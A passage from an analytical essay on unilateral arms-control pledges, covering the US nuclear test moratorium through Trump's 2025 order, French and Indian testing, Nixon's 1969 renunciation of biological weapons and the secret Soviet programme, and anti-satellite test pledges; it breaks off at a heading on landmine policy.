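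On 3 July 1993 Clinton extended the moratorium until at least September 1994. He said that if another country tested, he would have the Energy Department prepare to test too while he asked Congress for approval. By early September American intelligence analysts were certain that China was about to test. Graham describes a tense meeting in the White House Situation Room at which the Defense Secretary, Les Aspin, said, "Our policy should not be determined by what some people in Beijing do!" and everyone agreed. China tested in October, and the United States did not test in response.

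Graham took part in the debate and his side won, so other participants might assign the credit differently. But Medalia's account confirms the July decision and its conditions. The Chinese test met Clinton's condition for resuming testing, but he chose not to resume. The exit clause could end the moratorium only if officials wanted to use it, and by September 1993 even those who had argued for testing in May preferred to continue the moratorium.

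In January 1995 Clinton extended the moratorium until the CTBT entered into force, provided that countries signed the treaty by the end of September 1996. His administration also opposed loosening the law, telling Exon in June 1996 that an amendment before the Senate would relax the American ban just as China, the last country still testing, was preparing to stop (Congressional Record, 1996).

The CTBT opened for signature on 24 September 1996, and Clinton signed it that day. The American government interprets the treaty as banning any test that produces a self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction, a reading known as the zero-yield standard. The treaty can enter into force only when 44 named countries have ratified it, and nine of those ratifications are missing. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified,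 while Russia ratified and later withdrew its ratification.

Clinton sent the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty to the Senate in September 1997. Jesse Helms, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, called it "scarcely more than a sham" as a measure against proliferation and refused to take it up. In the summer of 1999 Democrats pressed for a vote, and the Republican leader, Trent Lott, scheduled one at short notice. Senators on both sides soon saw that the treaty would fail and tried to postpone the vote, but the Senate had fixed the date by unanimous consent and some members would not agree to change it. On 13 October 1999 the Senate rejected the treaty, with 48 votes for and 51 against. Approval required a two-thirds majority.

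The American pause did not depend on the treaty, so it survived the vote. Clinton had promised to maintain it until the treaty entered into force, which now looked very distant, so his promise became open-ended in practice.

George W. Bush kept the moratorium he inherited but opposed ratifying the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. J. D. Crouch, one of his defence officials, set out this policy in January 2002, saying the administration would "continue to adhere to a testing moratorium" and wanted to shorten the time it would need to prepare a test. Bush's press secretary said the president had not ruled out testing but had no plans for it. Five years later, Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice wrote to a senator that the administration could give no guarantees about the moratorium, because it might someday find a warhead problem that only a test could diagnose. When a defence bill called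 for ratification, the White House objected to tying "the hands of a future administration".

Bush could consistently keep the moratorium while opposing a treaty. He had no test he wanted to carry out, and a voluntary pause left him free to test later, which a treaty would have prevented. His administration was suspicious of binding agreements, so the moratorium's legal weakness was a reason to keep it.

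Barack Obama promised in April 2009 to pursue ratification of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty "immediately and aggressively" and put his vice president, Joe Biden, in charge of winning over the Senate, but he never secured enough votes. Donald Trump's first administration endorsed the moratorium in its 2018 review of nuclear policy. In May 2020 the press reported that Trump's officials had discussed a test, which some advocates thought would help bring Russia and China into arms talks. No test followed, and the Congressional Research Service records that both the Trump and Biden administrations later reaffirmed the moratorium.

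### Replacing tests with science

In 1993 Clinton gave the weapons laboratories an alternative to testing called stockpile stewardship, a programme for judging without nuclear explosions whether ageing warheads still work. Scientists take measurements, run computer simulations and carry out subcritical experiments, which use conventional explosives to compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. By May 2024 they had carried out 34 subcritical experiments since the moratorium began.

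Since 2003 the law has required the directors of the three laboratories and the commander of the country's nuclear forces to assess the stockpile's safety, reliability and performance every year for the president and Congress. As part of the assessment, these officials, who are best placed to judge, say whether tests are necessary. If they said they needed a test, a president would find the pause very hard to defend, but so far they haven't. In August 2024 the head of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that runs the programme, said there were "no technical reasons" to test. A National Academy of Sciences panel had reached a similar view in 2002.

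Maintaining the stockpile without testing is expensive. Medalia puts the 2010 budget for this work at $6.4 billion. For 2026 the NNSA asked for $4.2 billion for research, technology and engineering alone, $1.1 billion more than a year earlier. This spending probably won political support for the moratorium as well as producing knowledge. During the testing pauses of 1958–61 and 1985–87, weapons designers' main work stopped and they lobbied to restart it. After 1993 the American laboratories had a well-funded alternative to testing. O'Leary told Graham that ending tests would take a lot of laboratory support, and her official in charge of the weapons programme, who sat in on the conversation, did not object.

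The United States also had more testing experience to draw on than any other country. By its own count it carried out 1,054 tests. Medalia cites estimates of 715 for the Soviet Union, 210 for France and 45 each for Britain and China. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos laboratory, argued in November 2025 that new American tests would let Russia and China resume testing too and catch up. Eisenhower's science adviser made much the same argument for a halt in 1958.

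That explains American restraint better than Russian or Chinese restraint, since by the same logic the halt puts Russia and China at a disadvantage. Yet Russia has not openly tested since 1990, nor China since 1996. If either resumed first, it would take the blame and free the United States, which has the best laboratories and the most data, to resume testing too.

In 2024, a former Trump administration official argued that the United States should go beyond stewardship and test new weapons to stay ahead of Russia and China combined. Some analysts worry that new warhead designs will lead to demands for tests. Under the stewardship programme, scientists can vouch for tested designs more easily than untested ones.

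Clinton also required the laboratories to keep the ability to resume testing within 24 to 36 months of a presidential order, which is still the goal. The NNSA has had no separate budget for test readiness since 2010. A National Academies study found in 2012 that environmental, health and safety rules account for more of the delay than equipment or technical needs. A president could waive those rules by declaring a national emergency, but otherwise a test ordered early in a presidential term might not take place until late in that term.

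### France resumes, then stops for good

François Mitterrand, France's Socialist president, suspended nuclear tests in April 1992. According to Graham, the decision apparently surprised his own military. He kept the moratorium after conservatives won control of the government in 1993, although many of them wanted to resume testing. The moratorium did not bind later presidents. France had passed no law against testing, its South Pacific test site remained available, and its weapons designers still had a list of tests they wanted.

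Jacques Chirac, a conservative, became president on 17 May 1995. On 13 June he announced that France would conduct eight tests between September 1995 and May 1996 and then sign the CTBT. His government wanted to check a new warhead for submarine missiles, confirm that older weapons were reliable and collect data for computer simulation. France conducted the first test at Mururoa atoll on 5 September.

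After Chirac decided to break France's pause in testing, rioters in Tahiti burned part of the airport, shoppers in several countries boycotted French wine, and Chile and New Zealand recalled their ambassadors. French commandos seized Greenpeace ships near the test site. New Zealand returned to the International Court of Justice, which had ruled in 1974 that France's promise to end atmospheric tests was binding. The court dismissed New Zealand's request because the earlier case concerned atmospheric tests and the new ones were underground. France was still keeping that promise, and the court had never declared the later pause binding.

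Chirac stopped after six of eight planned tests, the last on 27 January 1996, saying France had the data it needed. The protests may have helped persuade him to drop the other two, but he had always planned to finish before the test ban treaty was ready. In August 1995, during the protests, France came out for a treaty that banned nuclear explosions of any size, and the United States did the same a day later. France signed the treaty in September 1996, ratified it in 1998 and dismantled its Pacific test sites. A later president would have to find and build a new site before resuming such tests.

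Competition does little to explain why France resumed testing under Chirac. China was still testing, but it had also been testing when Mitterrand stopped. Russia, Britain and the United States were not testing, and the reasons Chirac gave concerned France's own arsenal. When he took office, the military still wanted tests, and only his predecessor had promised not to hold them. The coming test ban treaty gave him a last chance to test.

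Two years before Chirac's decision, Clinton had turned down a similar offer of a final test series before a treaty. The laboratory directors' experts had told him the stockpile was sound for a decade, and the United States had nearly five times as many past tests to draw on as France. Chirac's experts told him they needed more data. The two presidents also had different aims, so the laboratories' advice cannot fully explain why they chose differently. But the contrast suggests that a president can keep a predecessor's moratorium much more easily when the people who would do the testing say they can manage without it.

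The French tests did less damage than Graham had feared when he argued against American tests. Neither Russia nor the United States resumed testing in response. The tests also came too late to affect the permanent extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which its members had agreed to in May 1995, a month before Chirac's announcement.

### India tests and then stops

India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, calling the test peaceful, and did not test again until 1998. It declared no moratorium in those 24 years, so the 1998 tests broke no promise. The Congress party government of P. V. Narasimha Rao had prepared to test in late 1995 but held off after American satellites spotted the work and Washington objected. In 1996 India refused to sign the CTBT, complaining that the treaty did not commit the nuclear powers to disarm.

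Atal Bihari Vajpayee's coalition, led by the Hindu nationalist Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), took office on 19 March 1998. India tested nuclear devices on 11 and 13 May, less than eight weeks later. The change of government clearly mattered, because the BJP had campaigned on making India a nuclear weapons state. It mainly affected the decision to test and its timing, since scientists had developed the devices under earlier governments. Pakistan then tested on 28 and 30 May.

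After their nuclear tests, India and Pakistan both declared moratoria, although in the summer of 2000 each said the time was not right to sign the CTBT, according to the Congressional Research Service (2002). The United States barred American banks from lending to either government and opposed loans from international institutions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *India-Pakistan Nuclear Tests and U.S. Response*. George Bunn wondered in *The Status of Norms Against Nuclear Testing* whether the worldwide pause could survive these tests and the U.S. Senate's refusal to consider the treaty, but no established nuclear power openly resumed testing.

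India's moratorium first faced a change of government in May 2004, when a coalition led by the Congress party defeated Vajpayee. The new prime minister, Manmohan Singh, kept the moratorium and repeated the commitment in a joint statement with George W. Bush in July 2005. The two governments were negotiating a deal to let India buy nuclear fuel and reactors abroad for civilian power. In September 2008 India's foreign minister reaffirmed the moratorium the day before the countries that control nuclear exports lifted their restrictions on India. Under a 2006 American law, the exemption the deal depends on ends if India tests. The BJP returned to power under Narendra Modi in 2014 and has not tested either.

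India had a reason to resume testing. In 2009 K. Santhanam, a senior scientist in the 1998 programme, said publicly that India's hydrogen bomb had produced much less energy than the government claimed and that more tests were needed. The government rejected this. If he was right, India has kept its moratorium for decades despite doubts about its most powerful weapon and only a handful of tests to draw on. That weakens the idea that a moratorium lasts only when a country has already done all the tests it wants. Singh's government risked losing access to foreign fuel and technology if it tested, a risk Vajpayee's had not faced in 1998. India's restraint therefore does not prove that its promise held it back, because a country that wanted this trade would have had the same reason not to test even without a promise.

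### Trump's order and what followed

Russia withdrew its ratification of the CTBT in November 2023, saying it was matching the United States, which had never ratified. Russia remained a signatory and kept its moratorium. The US State Department had claimed since 2019 that Russia had carried out weapons experiments with a nuclear yield above zero, and it had also raised concerns about China's activities.

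These claims concern explosions far smaller than those of the Cold War. The National Academies has noted that Russia and China may consider weapons experiments lawful under the CTBT if they release only a tiny amount of nuclear energy. Graham recalls that in 1993 Clinton's cabinet members agreed to seek an exemption for such experiments, with yields up to the equivalent of four pounds of explosive, before the government settled on a zero-yield limit two years later.

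On 29 October 2025 Trump posted that he had instructed the Department of War, his name for the Defense Department, to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" because of other countries' testing programmes. He said the process would begin immediately. In a television interview a few days later he said, "I don't want to be the only country that doesn't test." The Energy Department is responsible for nuclear tests, and its secretary, Chris Wright, said the United States was not planning nuclear explosions "at this time".

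Trump's officials disagreed about the facts behind the order. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, said Russia and China had both tested. Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate intelligence committee, said the CIA believed both had recently exceeded the zero-yield standard. Vice Admiral Richard Correll, Trump's nominee to command the nuclear forces, told a Senate hearing that neither country had carried out an explosive test. They may have been using the word "test" differently. If Trump meant to match what Ratcliffe and Cotton described, "an equal basis" would imply very small underground experiments. A full-scale explosion would go well beyond anything his officials had accused Russia or China of doing.

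China denied the charge in November and said it was keeping its moratorium. Vladimir Putin, who had said in October that Russia would "respond in kind" if others tested, told his officials to propose first steps towards preparing for tests. Neither his order nor Trump's was itself a test. In mid-December the Congressional Research Service still found it unclear whether Trump's announcement had changed American policy.

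In early 2026 the United States made a more specific accusation, that China had carried out a very small nuclear explosion at its Lop Nur site in June 2020. The organisation that runs the CTBT's monitoring network responded on 17 February, and the Norwegian seismological institute NORSAR examined the evidence separately. In the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), Daryl Kimball describes the data from both as inconclusive and says nobody has independently confirmed the American accusations against either China or Russia. Kimball campaigns for the treaty, but he allows that China might have tested as alleged.

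The network has 321 monitoring stations, but it still cannot always tell a very small underground nuclear explosion from an earthquake or a conventional blast. The treaty would let inspectors visit a suspicious site at short notice, but only once it enters into force. The countries that have not ratified it, including both the accuser and the accused in this case, are therefore preventing the inspections that would be the best way to settle the matter.

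Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, reported on 1 October that US government scientists had set off a large conventional explosion in an underground tunnel that year to learn how to recognise a muffled nuclear test. China is alleged to carry out such tests, and Eisenhower's advisers worried about the same technique in 1959. The experiment did not breach the moratorium and might make breaches by others easier to detect.

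Congress has not settled the question either. Dina Titus, a Nevada Democrat, introduced a bill in 2025 to ban explosive tests, and Nevada Senator Jacky Rosen promised to do everything she could to stop one. Exchange Monitor (2026) reported that in June 2026 Representative Pat Ryan withdrew an amendment on nuclear testing from the House defence bill. The committees that wrote the previous year's bill had asked the NNSA how long a full-scale test would take to prepare and what it would cost.

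On 9 October 2026 Kimball still described American testing as something Trump had threatened to resume, and the United States had not conducted an explosive test since Trump's order in October 2025. This is weak evidence of restraint, because no test would have happened yet even if the administration were carrying out the order at the normal pace. If preparations take 24 to 36 months, the test would happen between October 2027 and October 2028. Cortright thought 18 months might be enough, but even that would put the test in the spring of 2027.

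## The American renunciation of biological weapons in 1969

On 25 November 1969 Richard Nixon announced that the United States was giving up biological weapons. He did not wait for the Soviet Union to do the same, and he set no end date or exit clause. No later president has openly reversed the decision, although the Soviet Union secretly went on to build the largest biological weapons programme in history.

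### What Nixon gave up and what he kept

In the State Department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), Nixon renounced the use of all biological weapons, including those meant to make people ill without killing them. He confined American work to defence, such as immunisation and safety measures, and told the Secretary of Defense to recommend how to dispose of the existing weapons. He still allowed research into how an agent could be used offensively where scientists needed it to develop a defence. That exception is hard to police, because a laboratory may have to grow the same organism to test a vaccine as it would to fill a bomb.

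Nixon decided to keep chemical weapons, however, to deter or retaliate against a chemical attack, and promised only that the United States would not use them first.

The announcement did not settle what would happen to toxins, which are poisons made by living organisms. They are chemicals, but the only practical way to produce those of military interest was to grow the organisms. Mauroni (2014), in *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy*, reprints the memorandum in which Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, gave him the options of keeping toxin weapons, giving up only those made from organisms, or giving up all of them. Kissinger recommended the second option because he thought that if Nixon renounced a weapon made by purely chemical means, people would ask why he was keeping the other chemical weapons. But a synthetic toxin would be identical to a natural one, so the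 policy might look like a loophole. In February 1970 Nixon went further than Kissinger's recommendation and gave up all toxin weapons.

### Why he did it

Melvin Laird, Nixon's Defense Secretary, asked for a review of chemical and biological weapons in the spring of 1969, according to the State Department's guide to the declassified papers, *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. The National Security Archive (2001), a research institute in Washington, published key documents on the decision in October 2001, after the attacks of 11 September revived fears of germ warfare.

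The review found little military use for the weapons. National Security Council staff wrote in a summary for a meeting on 30 October that biological agents were hard to control and their effects hard to predict. They would probably add nothing in an all-out nuclear war. They were also poorly suited to retaliation, because a country might take a long time to notice a germ attack, and its own biological weapons would then take more time to make anyone ill. Nixon's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, estimated perhaps two weeks for incubation and two more to retaliate.

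General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued for keeping the weapons at a meeting with Nixon on 18 November. He said that they helped to deter a Soviet attack and cost only $7 million a year for agents and delivery systems. Without them, the United States would have to answer a germ attack with massive conventional force or with nuclear weapons, which risked escalation. He also pointed out that the Americans could not verify what the Soviets had. The plant at Pine Bluff, Arkansas, could start production within 30 days, but would take two to three years to reactivate once closed.

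Wheeler did not press the point very hard. Later in the meeting he said, "We don't feel as strongly about BW [biological warfare] as about CW [chemical warfare]", and added that the chiefs would like a minimal research programme aimed at defence. Every other agency already supported research for defence only.

The military verdict was less certain than the summary suggests. Jonathan Tucker, a specialist in chemical and biological weapons, wrote in *Biological warfare*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that secret American field trials had shown germ weapons could kill on a huge scale. According to a footnote in the main review paper, tests also indicated that the weapons could be controlled in non-strategic attacks. Tucker found it plausible that American planners feared a "poor man's atomic bomb", a cheap weapon that poor countries could use to counter the American nuclear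 arsenal. By calling germ weapons useless, Nixon could discourage others from acquiring them.

Neither the staff summary nor the minutes of the November meeting mention this motive, so it remains an inference. Officials came closest to it in the debate over toxins, when the Under Secretary of State and the head of the arms control agency warned that American interest could increase other countries' interest. If Tucker is right, Nixon had a reason to give up biological weapons even if they worked, because the United States already had nuclear weapons and stood to lose from the spread of cheaper weapons of mass destruction.

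Public anger also mattered, though most of it was about chemicals. In 1968 thousands of sheep died near an Army proving ground in Utah after a nerve gas test, and critics at home and abroad were attacking the use of herbicides and tear gas in Vietnam. Tucker also stresses the effect of television reports about the weapons programmes in early 1969. Laird worried that people who opposed biological weapons would go on to oppose chemical ones, which he considered necessary for deterrence, so he saw renouncing germ weapons partly as a way to protect the chemical arsenal. He told Kissinger that nobody could support biological warfare and pressed Nixon to stop using one term for both programmes. Nixon agreed, and his order abolished the phrase "chemical and biological warfare". Mauroni thinks this strategy worked badly, because Congress went on treating the two together and held up new chemical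 weapons for years.

### What made the decision hard to reverse

At first the renunciation was only a presidential policy, which a successor could have withdrawn with a signature. But by then the weapons would have decayed unless the Army had kept replacing them. Maintaining the stock of wheat rust, a crop disease, took 16 new tons a year at a cost of $800,000. The government had already stopped replenishing stocks during the review, and the Army destroyed what was left between 1971 and 1973.

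In 1975 a Senate committee under Frank Church revealed that CIA officers had disobeyed Nixon's order by keeping about 11 grams of shellfish toxin. The quantity was tiny by military standards, but the White House had not noticed it for five years.

Nixon also converted the facilities to other uses and gave their staff other work. Part of Fort Detrick in Maryland, the centre of the weapons research, became a cancer research centre, and the biological plant at Pine Bluff became a federal toxicology laboratory. At the November meeting, Nixon had suggested moving some programmes to the health department, which he said "relaxes the scientists" and where the government could still get the information it needed. The Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention Yet Another Nixon Legacy* (2012) wrongly credits him with stopping all research. The Army kept a defensive laboratory at Fort Detrick.

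This left few people with an interest in restarting the programme. The Joint Chiefs had never cared much about it, and many of the scientists could continue working in medicine or defence. Nuclear weapons designers had much stronger backing from their armed forces when they pressed for an end to the test pauses.

A defence spending law that took effect on 19 November 1969, six days before Nixon's announcement, restricted the transport, open-air testing, procurement and disposal of biological agents and lethal chemical agents. The *Annual Review of US Chemical Warfare and Biological Research Programs* (1970) records that Congress amended the restrictions in October 1970. A president who wanted to rebuild the arsenal would have faced these legal restrictions and needed money from the legislature that had imposed them.

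The strongest obstacle to reversing the renunciation was the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972. Britain had proposed a ban on biological weapons separate from any ban on chemical ones in July 1969, and Nixon endorsed its principles that November. The Convention forbids members to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents and toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification, and it requires them to destroy any weapons they have. Nixon sent it to the Senate in August 1972, the Senate approved it in December 1974, and it came into force in March 1975. The United States could still leave on three months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. But to make germ weapons, it would have had to either announce its withdrawal or break the treaty in secret.

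The Convention has no inspectors. Kissinger told Nixon in 1969 that the British draft lacked on-site verification, and that nobody in the government wanted to accept it as it stood. Under the final text, a country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. American officials had insisted on inspections in the nuclear test talks, but they accepted a biological treaty without any, probably because they had already decided to give up the weapons whatever the Soviets did.

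### How later presidents treated it

Gerald Ford completed the ratification of the Biological Weapons Convention in January 1975. In January 1978 Jimmy Carter rescinded Nixon's order and replaced it with a similar one. His directive confirmed that the United States had destroyed its stocks and tied its programmes to the Convention. The policy thus passed from Republican presidents to a Democrat with very little change.

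Ronald Reagan's presidency was a harder test of the renunciation. His administration publicly accused the Soviet Union of violating the Convention and spent much more on biological defence, but it did not revive the offensive biological programme. The United States had also stopped producing chemical weapons in 1969, and Reagan persuaded Congress to restart production. Rumsfeld, Ford's Defense Secretary, had earlier asked unsuccessfully for $15 million for a plant to make binary shells, in which two less dangerous chemicals combine to form nerve gas. His department argued that the American chemical arsenal was inferior to the Soviet one and slowly deteriorating. Carter had then kept chemical forces as they were while he negotiated with Moscow. George H. W. Bush later cancelled Reagan's programme in anticipation of a treaty banning chemical weapons.

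George W. Bush kept the ban on biological weapons but in 2001 rejected a proposed system of declarations and inspections to enforce it, saying that the system would not catch cheats and would expose American defensive and commercial secrets. That September the New York Times reported that the CIA had tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb and that the Pentagon planned to engineer a more potent strain of anthrax. Officials said both projects were defensive, but outsiders could not check the claim. Nixon's exception had left room for this kind of work. In September 2025 Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Convention.

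### The secret Soviet programme

The Soviet Union was a founding party to the Convention, but it had worked on biological weapons for decades and greatly expanded that work soon after signing. In 1973 its leaders approved a new programme based on modern genetics, and the following year they set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that made some real medicines and vaccines as cover for weapons research. The defence ministry also ran its own laboratories.

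In the briefing he had prepared for Nixon's meeting in November 1969, the CIA's director began by admitting that American knowledge of Soviet capabilities and intentions was very limited. Nixon remarked, "I hope we know more about ours than about theirs."

The first strong sign of a breach was an anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk in April 1979. News reached Washington in early 1980, soon after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The Carter administration asked Moscow for an explanation, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. According to a State Department history that Mauroni reprints, the Americans thought hundreds or even thousands had died. Matthew Meselson and colleagues investigated in Sverdlovsk in the early 1990s, identified at least 66 deaths, and found that most victims had been downwind of a military laboratory. Until then, some Western scientists, including Meselson,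 had considered the meat explanation plausible.

People who had worked in the wider programme confirmed that it existed. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989 and described a network of laboratories working on weapons, including an antibiotic-resistant strain of plague. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992. He said that the combined programme had employed tens of thousands of people, had prepared smallpox as a weapon and could have produced hundreds of tons of anthrax in wartime. Other specialists dispute some of his technical claims, and he later ran a biological defence business, but his description of the organisation matched Pasechnik's.

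Britain and the United States confronted Mikhail Gorbachev privately in 1990 and sent inspectors to four sites in January 1991, where their hosts still denied everything. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, admitted that the Soviet Union had continued an offensive programme in breach of the treaty, and ordered it to end. He also acknowledged that the Sverdlovsk anthrax had come from a military plant. Russia has never opened the defence ministry's main biological laboratories to foreign inspectors.

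The detection lag, the time between a secret breach and its discovery by the other side, was about six years if suspicion counts as discovery and about fifteen if discovery requires a witness. Alibek recalled that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's announcement and assumed that the Americans had hidden their programme better. Nixon had given up the weapons without offering inspections that might have persuaded them.

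### Whether the restraint withstood competition

The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons program for nearly twenty years, and the United States did not follow. But competitive pressure depends on what leaders believe, and in the 1970s American leaders did not know they were in a race. Their restraint in that decade is therefore almost no evidence of whether they would have held back against a rival program they knew about.

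The 1980s are better evidence, because Reagan believed that the Soviets were cheating and was willing to answer them with new chemical weapons, but did not ask for biological ones. The Biological Weapons Convention may explain part of the difference, since no comparable treaty yet banned the possession of chemical weapons. But it cannot explain why Nixon, in 1969, when neither was under such a ban, kept the chemical weapons his military wanted and gave up the biological weapons it could do without.

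Nixon's advisers also thought that a Soviet programme would not oblige the United States to have one. The council's staff did not think the country would lose by holding back alone, as a party does in the prisoner's dilemma, because germ weapons were too slow to be useful in retaliation and the United States had other ways to deter an attack. To protect itself against Soviet germ weapons, it needed vaccines, protective equipment and better warning, and Nixon had kept the research for those. On this view, the renunciation lasted more because the weapons had little value than because the Soviet programme was secret, though the secrecy did keep the policy from being tested early.

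Soviet leaders, who also had a vast nuclear arsenal, did not share the judgment that biological weapons had little value. A later American government could also have rejected it, particularly as genetic engineering improved. Kissinger had wanted to keep synthetic toxins because nobody knew where the research would lead. So far no president has publicly changed the American position. Since 2021 the State Department has accused Russia of maintaining an offensive biological programme, which Russia denies, but neither Joe Biden nor Trump has proposed American biological weapons in response.

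## Presidential pledges on anti-satellite tests and landmines

Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons was backed by a treaty within six years, but the American pledge not to test missiles that destroy satellites and the American ban on using landmines outside Korea have never become law. Each began as a Democratic president's decision, and Donald Trump inherited both. He scrapped the landmine ban twice but has left the satellite pledge in place. Congress has also legislated on both subjects, so a president's pledge can be compared with a statute.

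### The Soviet moratorium of 1983 and the American law of 1985

Between 1968 and 1982 the Soviet Union tested an anti-satellite weapon about twenty times, using a spacecraft that went into orbit, closed in on its target and exploded. In August 1983 the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, told visiting American senators that his country would launch no more such weapons as long as other countries, including the United States, also kept them out of space. The timing suited him because the United States was about to start testing a more agile weapon, a small missile that an F-15 fighter fired from high altitude.

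On 13 September 1985 one of these missiles hit Solwind, an ageing American research satellite, and broke it into nearly 300 pieces large enough to track from the ground. The Soviet government had warned that such a test would free it from its promise, but it did not resume testing. By then Andropov and his successor, Konstantin Chernenko, had died and Mikhail Gorbachev was in charge. The moratorium had survived two changes of leader and a test by the rival it was aimed at. The Soviet Union had not given up very much, though. Its weapon had failed in roughly half its tests and could reach only low orbits, and Andropov's promise not to launch it still allowed the country to keep it.

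Andropov had been unable to stop American tests against objects in space, but in December 1985 Congress barred them for as long as the Soviet Union also refrained. *Golden Dome*, a commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, recounts that Reagan threatened the next year to veto a bill that kept the ban. Congress still renewed it each year. The Air Force could not finish developing the missile without firing it at a real target, costs were rising, and the administration cancelled the program in 1988. The ban lapsed once there was no missile left to test.

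This restraint was reciprocal, based on a Soviet leader's statement and an American law. A Soviet test would have ended the American ban, so Gorbachev had a reason to keep the promise even though the Solwind test had entitled him to drop it.

### Four countries that destroyed satellites

No country destroyed a satellite with a missile again until January 2007, when China hit one of its own at an altitude of about 865 kilometres. The test created more than 3,500 trackable pieces of debris, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits*. Debris that high takes decades to fall. *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium*, by the Secure World Foundation, which campaigns for peaceful uses of space, reports that more than 2,500 of those pieces were still in orbit 18 years later.

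In February 2008 the United States destroyed a failed reconnaissance satellite with an SM-3, an interceptor built for missile defence. George W. Bush's administration said the satellite's fuel could harm people if it reached the ground. The interception produced about 175 trackable pieces of debris. India destroyed a satellite in March 2019, at an altitude low enough for most of the debris to burn up within months.

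Russia destroyed one of its own defunct satellites in November 2021. US Space Command counted more than 1,500 pieces of debris that day, and seven people aboard the International Space Station, two of them Russian, took shelter in their capsules. The Russian foreign ministry said the debris threatened nobody. Tests by the four countries have produced 6,904 catalogued pieces, of which 2,773 are still in orbit, according to the Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2026). Most of the pieces still in orbit come from the single Chinese test.

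### The pledge of April 2022

Vice President Kamala Harris announced on 18 April 2022 that the United States would not conduct "destructive, direct-ascent anti-satellite missile tests". A direct-ascent missile flies from the ground, a ship or an aircraft to its target without going into orbit. The pledge had no end date and did not depend on what Russia or China did.

The pledge was also narrow. The Carnegie Endowment (2022), a Washington research institute, pointed out that it still allowed the United States to fire such a missile at a simulated target, as Russia had done repeatedly before November 2021 without leaving debris in orbit. The pledge does not ban developing or deploying the missiles, or using them in a war. It also does not cover weapons that attack satellites from orbit, such as the Soviet one of the 1970s.

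Harris's pledge changed little for the Pentagon. The Secure World Foundation said in a statement carried by SatNews, *Secure World Foundation Applauds U.S. Government Policy Regarding ASAT Testing* (2022), that it formally declared what had been implicit American policy since 2008. The Federation of American Scientists explains that a satellite is an easier target than an incoming missile because it follows a predictable path and can hardly dodge, and that an interceptor built for missile defence can usually hit a satellite in low orbit. The United States can therefore keep proving the technology by shooting at missiles. The Lowy Institute's commentary concedes that it is hard to trust a weapon nobody may ever test destructively, but the American military had already gone 14 years without such a test before the pledge.

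Canada made the same pledge in May 2022, and Japan, Germany, Britain, South Korea and France were among those that followed. The Secure World Foundation's *Direct-Ascent Anti-Satellite Missile Tests* (2023) puts the total at 37 states in October 2023, when Costa Rica and Norway joined. Most of these countries had no anti-satellite missiles, so they gave up nothing by pledging. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly voted 155 to nine, with nine abstentions, to call on all states to make the commitment. China and Russia voted against and India abstained, SpaceNews reported. Of the four countries that have destroyed a satellite, only the United States has made the pledge.

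### What Trump has done with it

Trump has neither withdrawn nor repeated the pledge. In 2024, under Joe Biden, the United States told the UN's committee on the peaceful uses of outer space that it was pleased that 38 states had made national commitments. At the same committee in June 2025, Trump's delegate asked all states to refrain from destructive direct-ascent tests but did not mention that the United States had itself promised to do so (*U.S. Statement*, 2025).

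Later American statements are even vaguer. In October 2025 the United States (2025) told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that it wanted non-binding measures that would not limit its "freedom to operate in outer space", and did not mention anti-satellite tests. In July 2026 an American delegate gave a UN working group seven proposals for responsible behaviour in space. According to the Lowy Institute's commentary, none of them included the pledge.

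According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Trump also signed an order on space policy in December 2025 that removed some earlier directives. There is no public indication that it revoked the pledge, and in October 2026 the Lowy Institute's commentary still treated the pledge as in effect, although any administration could drop it. The United States has not tested a missile against a satellite since 2008. Trump has ignored the pledge while the armed forces have continued to keep it, and a foreign government would struggle to tell whether this reflects restraint or just a lack of interest.

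His larger plans for space are hard to reconcile with the spirit of the pledge. Golden Dome, the missile defence system he ordered in January 2025, is to include interceptors based in orbit. Raju (2026), in *Space security governance*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, warns that other countries would see these as possible anti-satellite weapons. The Los Angeles Times' *There's a lack of transparency in what space weapons nations are pursuing* (2026) reported that by early October 2026 the Air Force Secretary, Troy Meink, had confirmed that the United States already has weapons in orbit, though he did not say what they were. The pledge doesn't forbid any of this. It wouldn't even forbid a test in which an orbiting interceptor destroyed a satellite, though the debris would be just as dangerous. This narrow wording is probably one reason the administration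 hasn't revoked the pledge.

China and Russia have not moved towards the pledge. They want a treaty against placing weapons in orbit, which would prohibit Golden Dome's interceptors, and the United States rejects such a treaty as unverifiable. Each side is asking for a concession that matters more to the other than the one it is offered. A Pentagon official has confirmed that China tested a weapon in low orbit one October, according to CBS News' *Pentagon confirms China tested a space weapon*. Reuters, which first reported the test, described a weapon that physically strikes its target, but its sources said that no dangerous debris resulted. If they are right, the test would not have broken the American pledge. Neither China nor Russia is known to have carried out a debris-making missile test since Russia's in 2021, but three of the four countries that have conducted such tests have done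 so only once with a modern missile, so a gap of five years is weak evidence of restraint.

### Landmine policy from Obama to Trump

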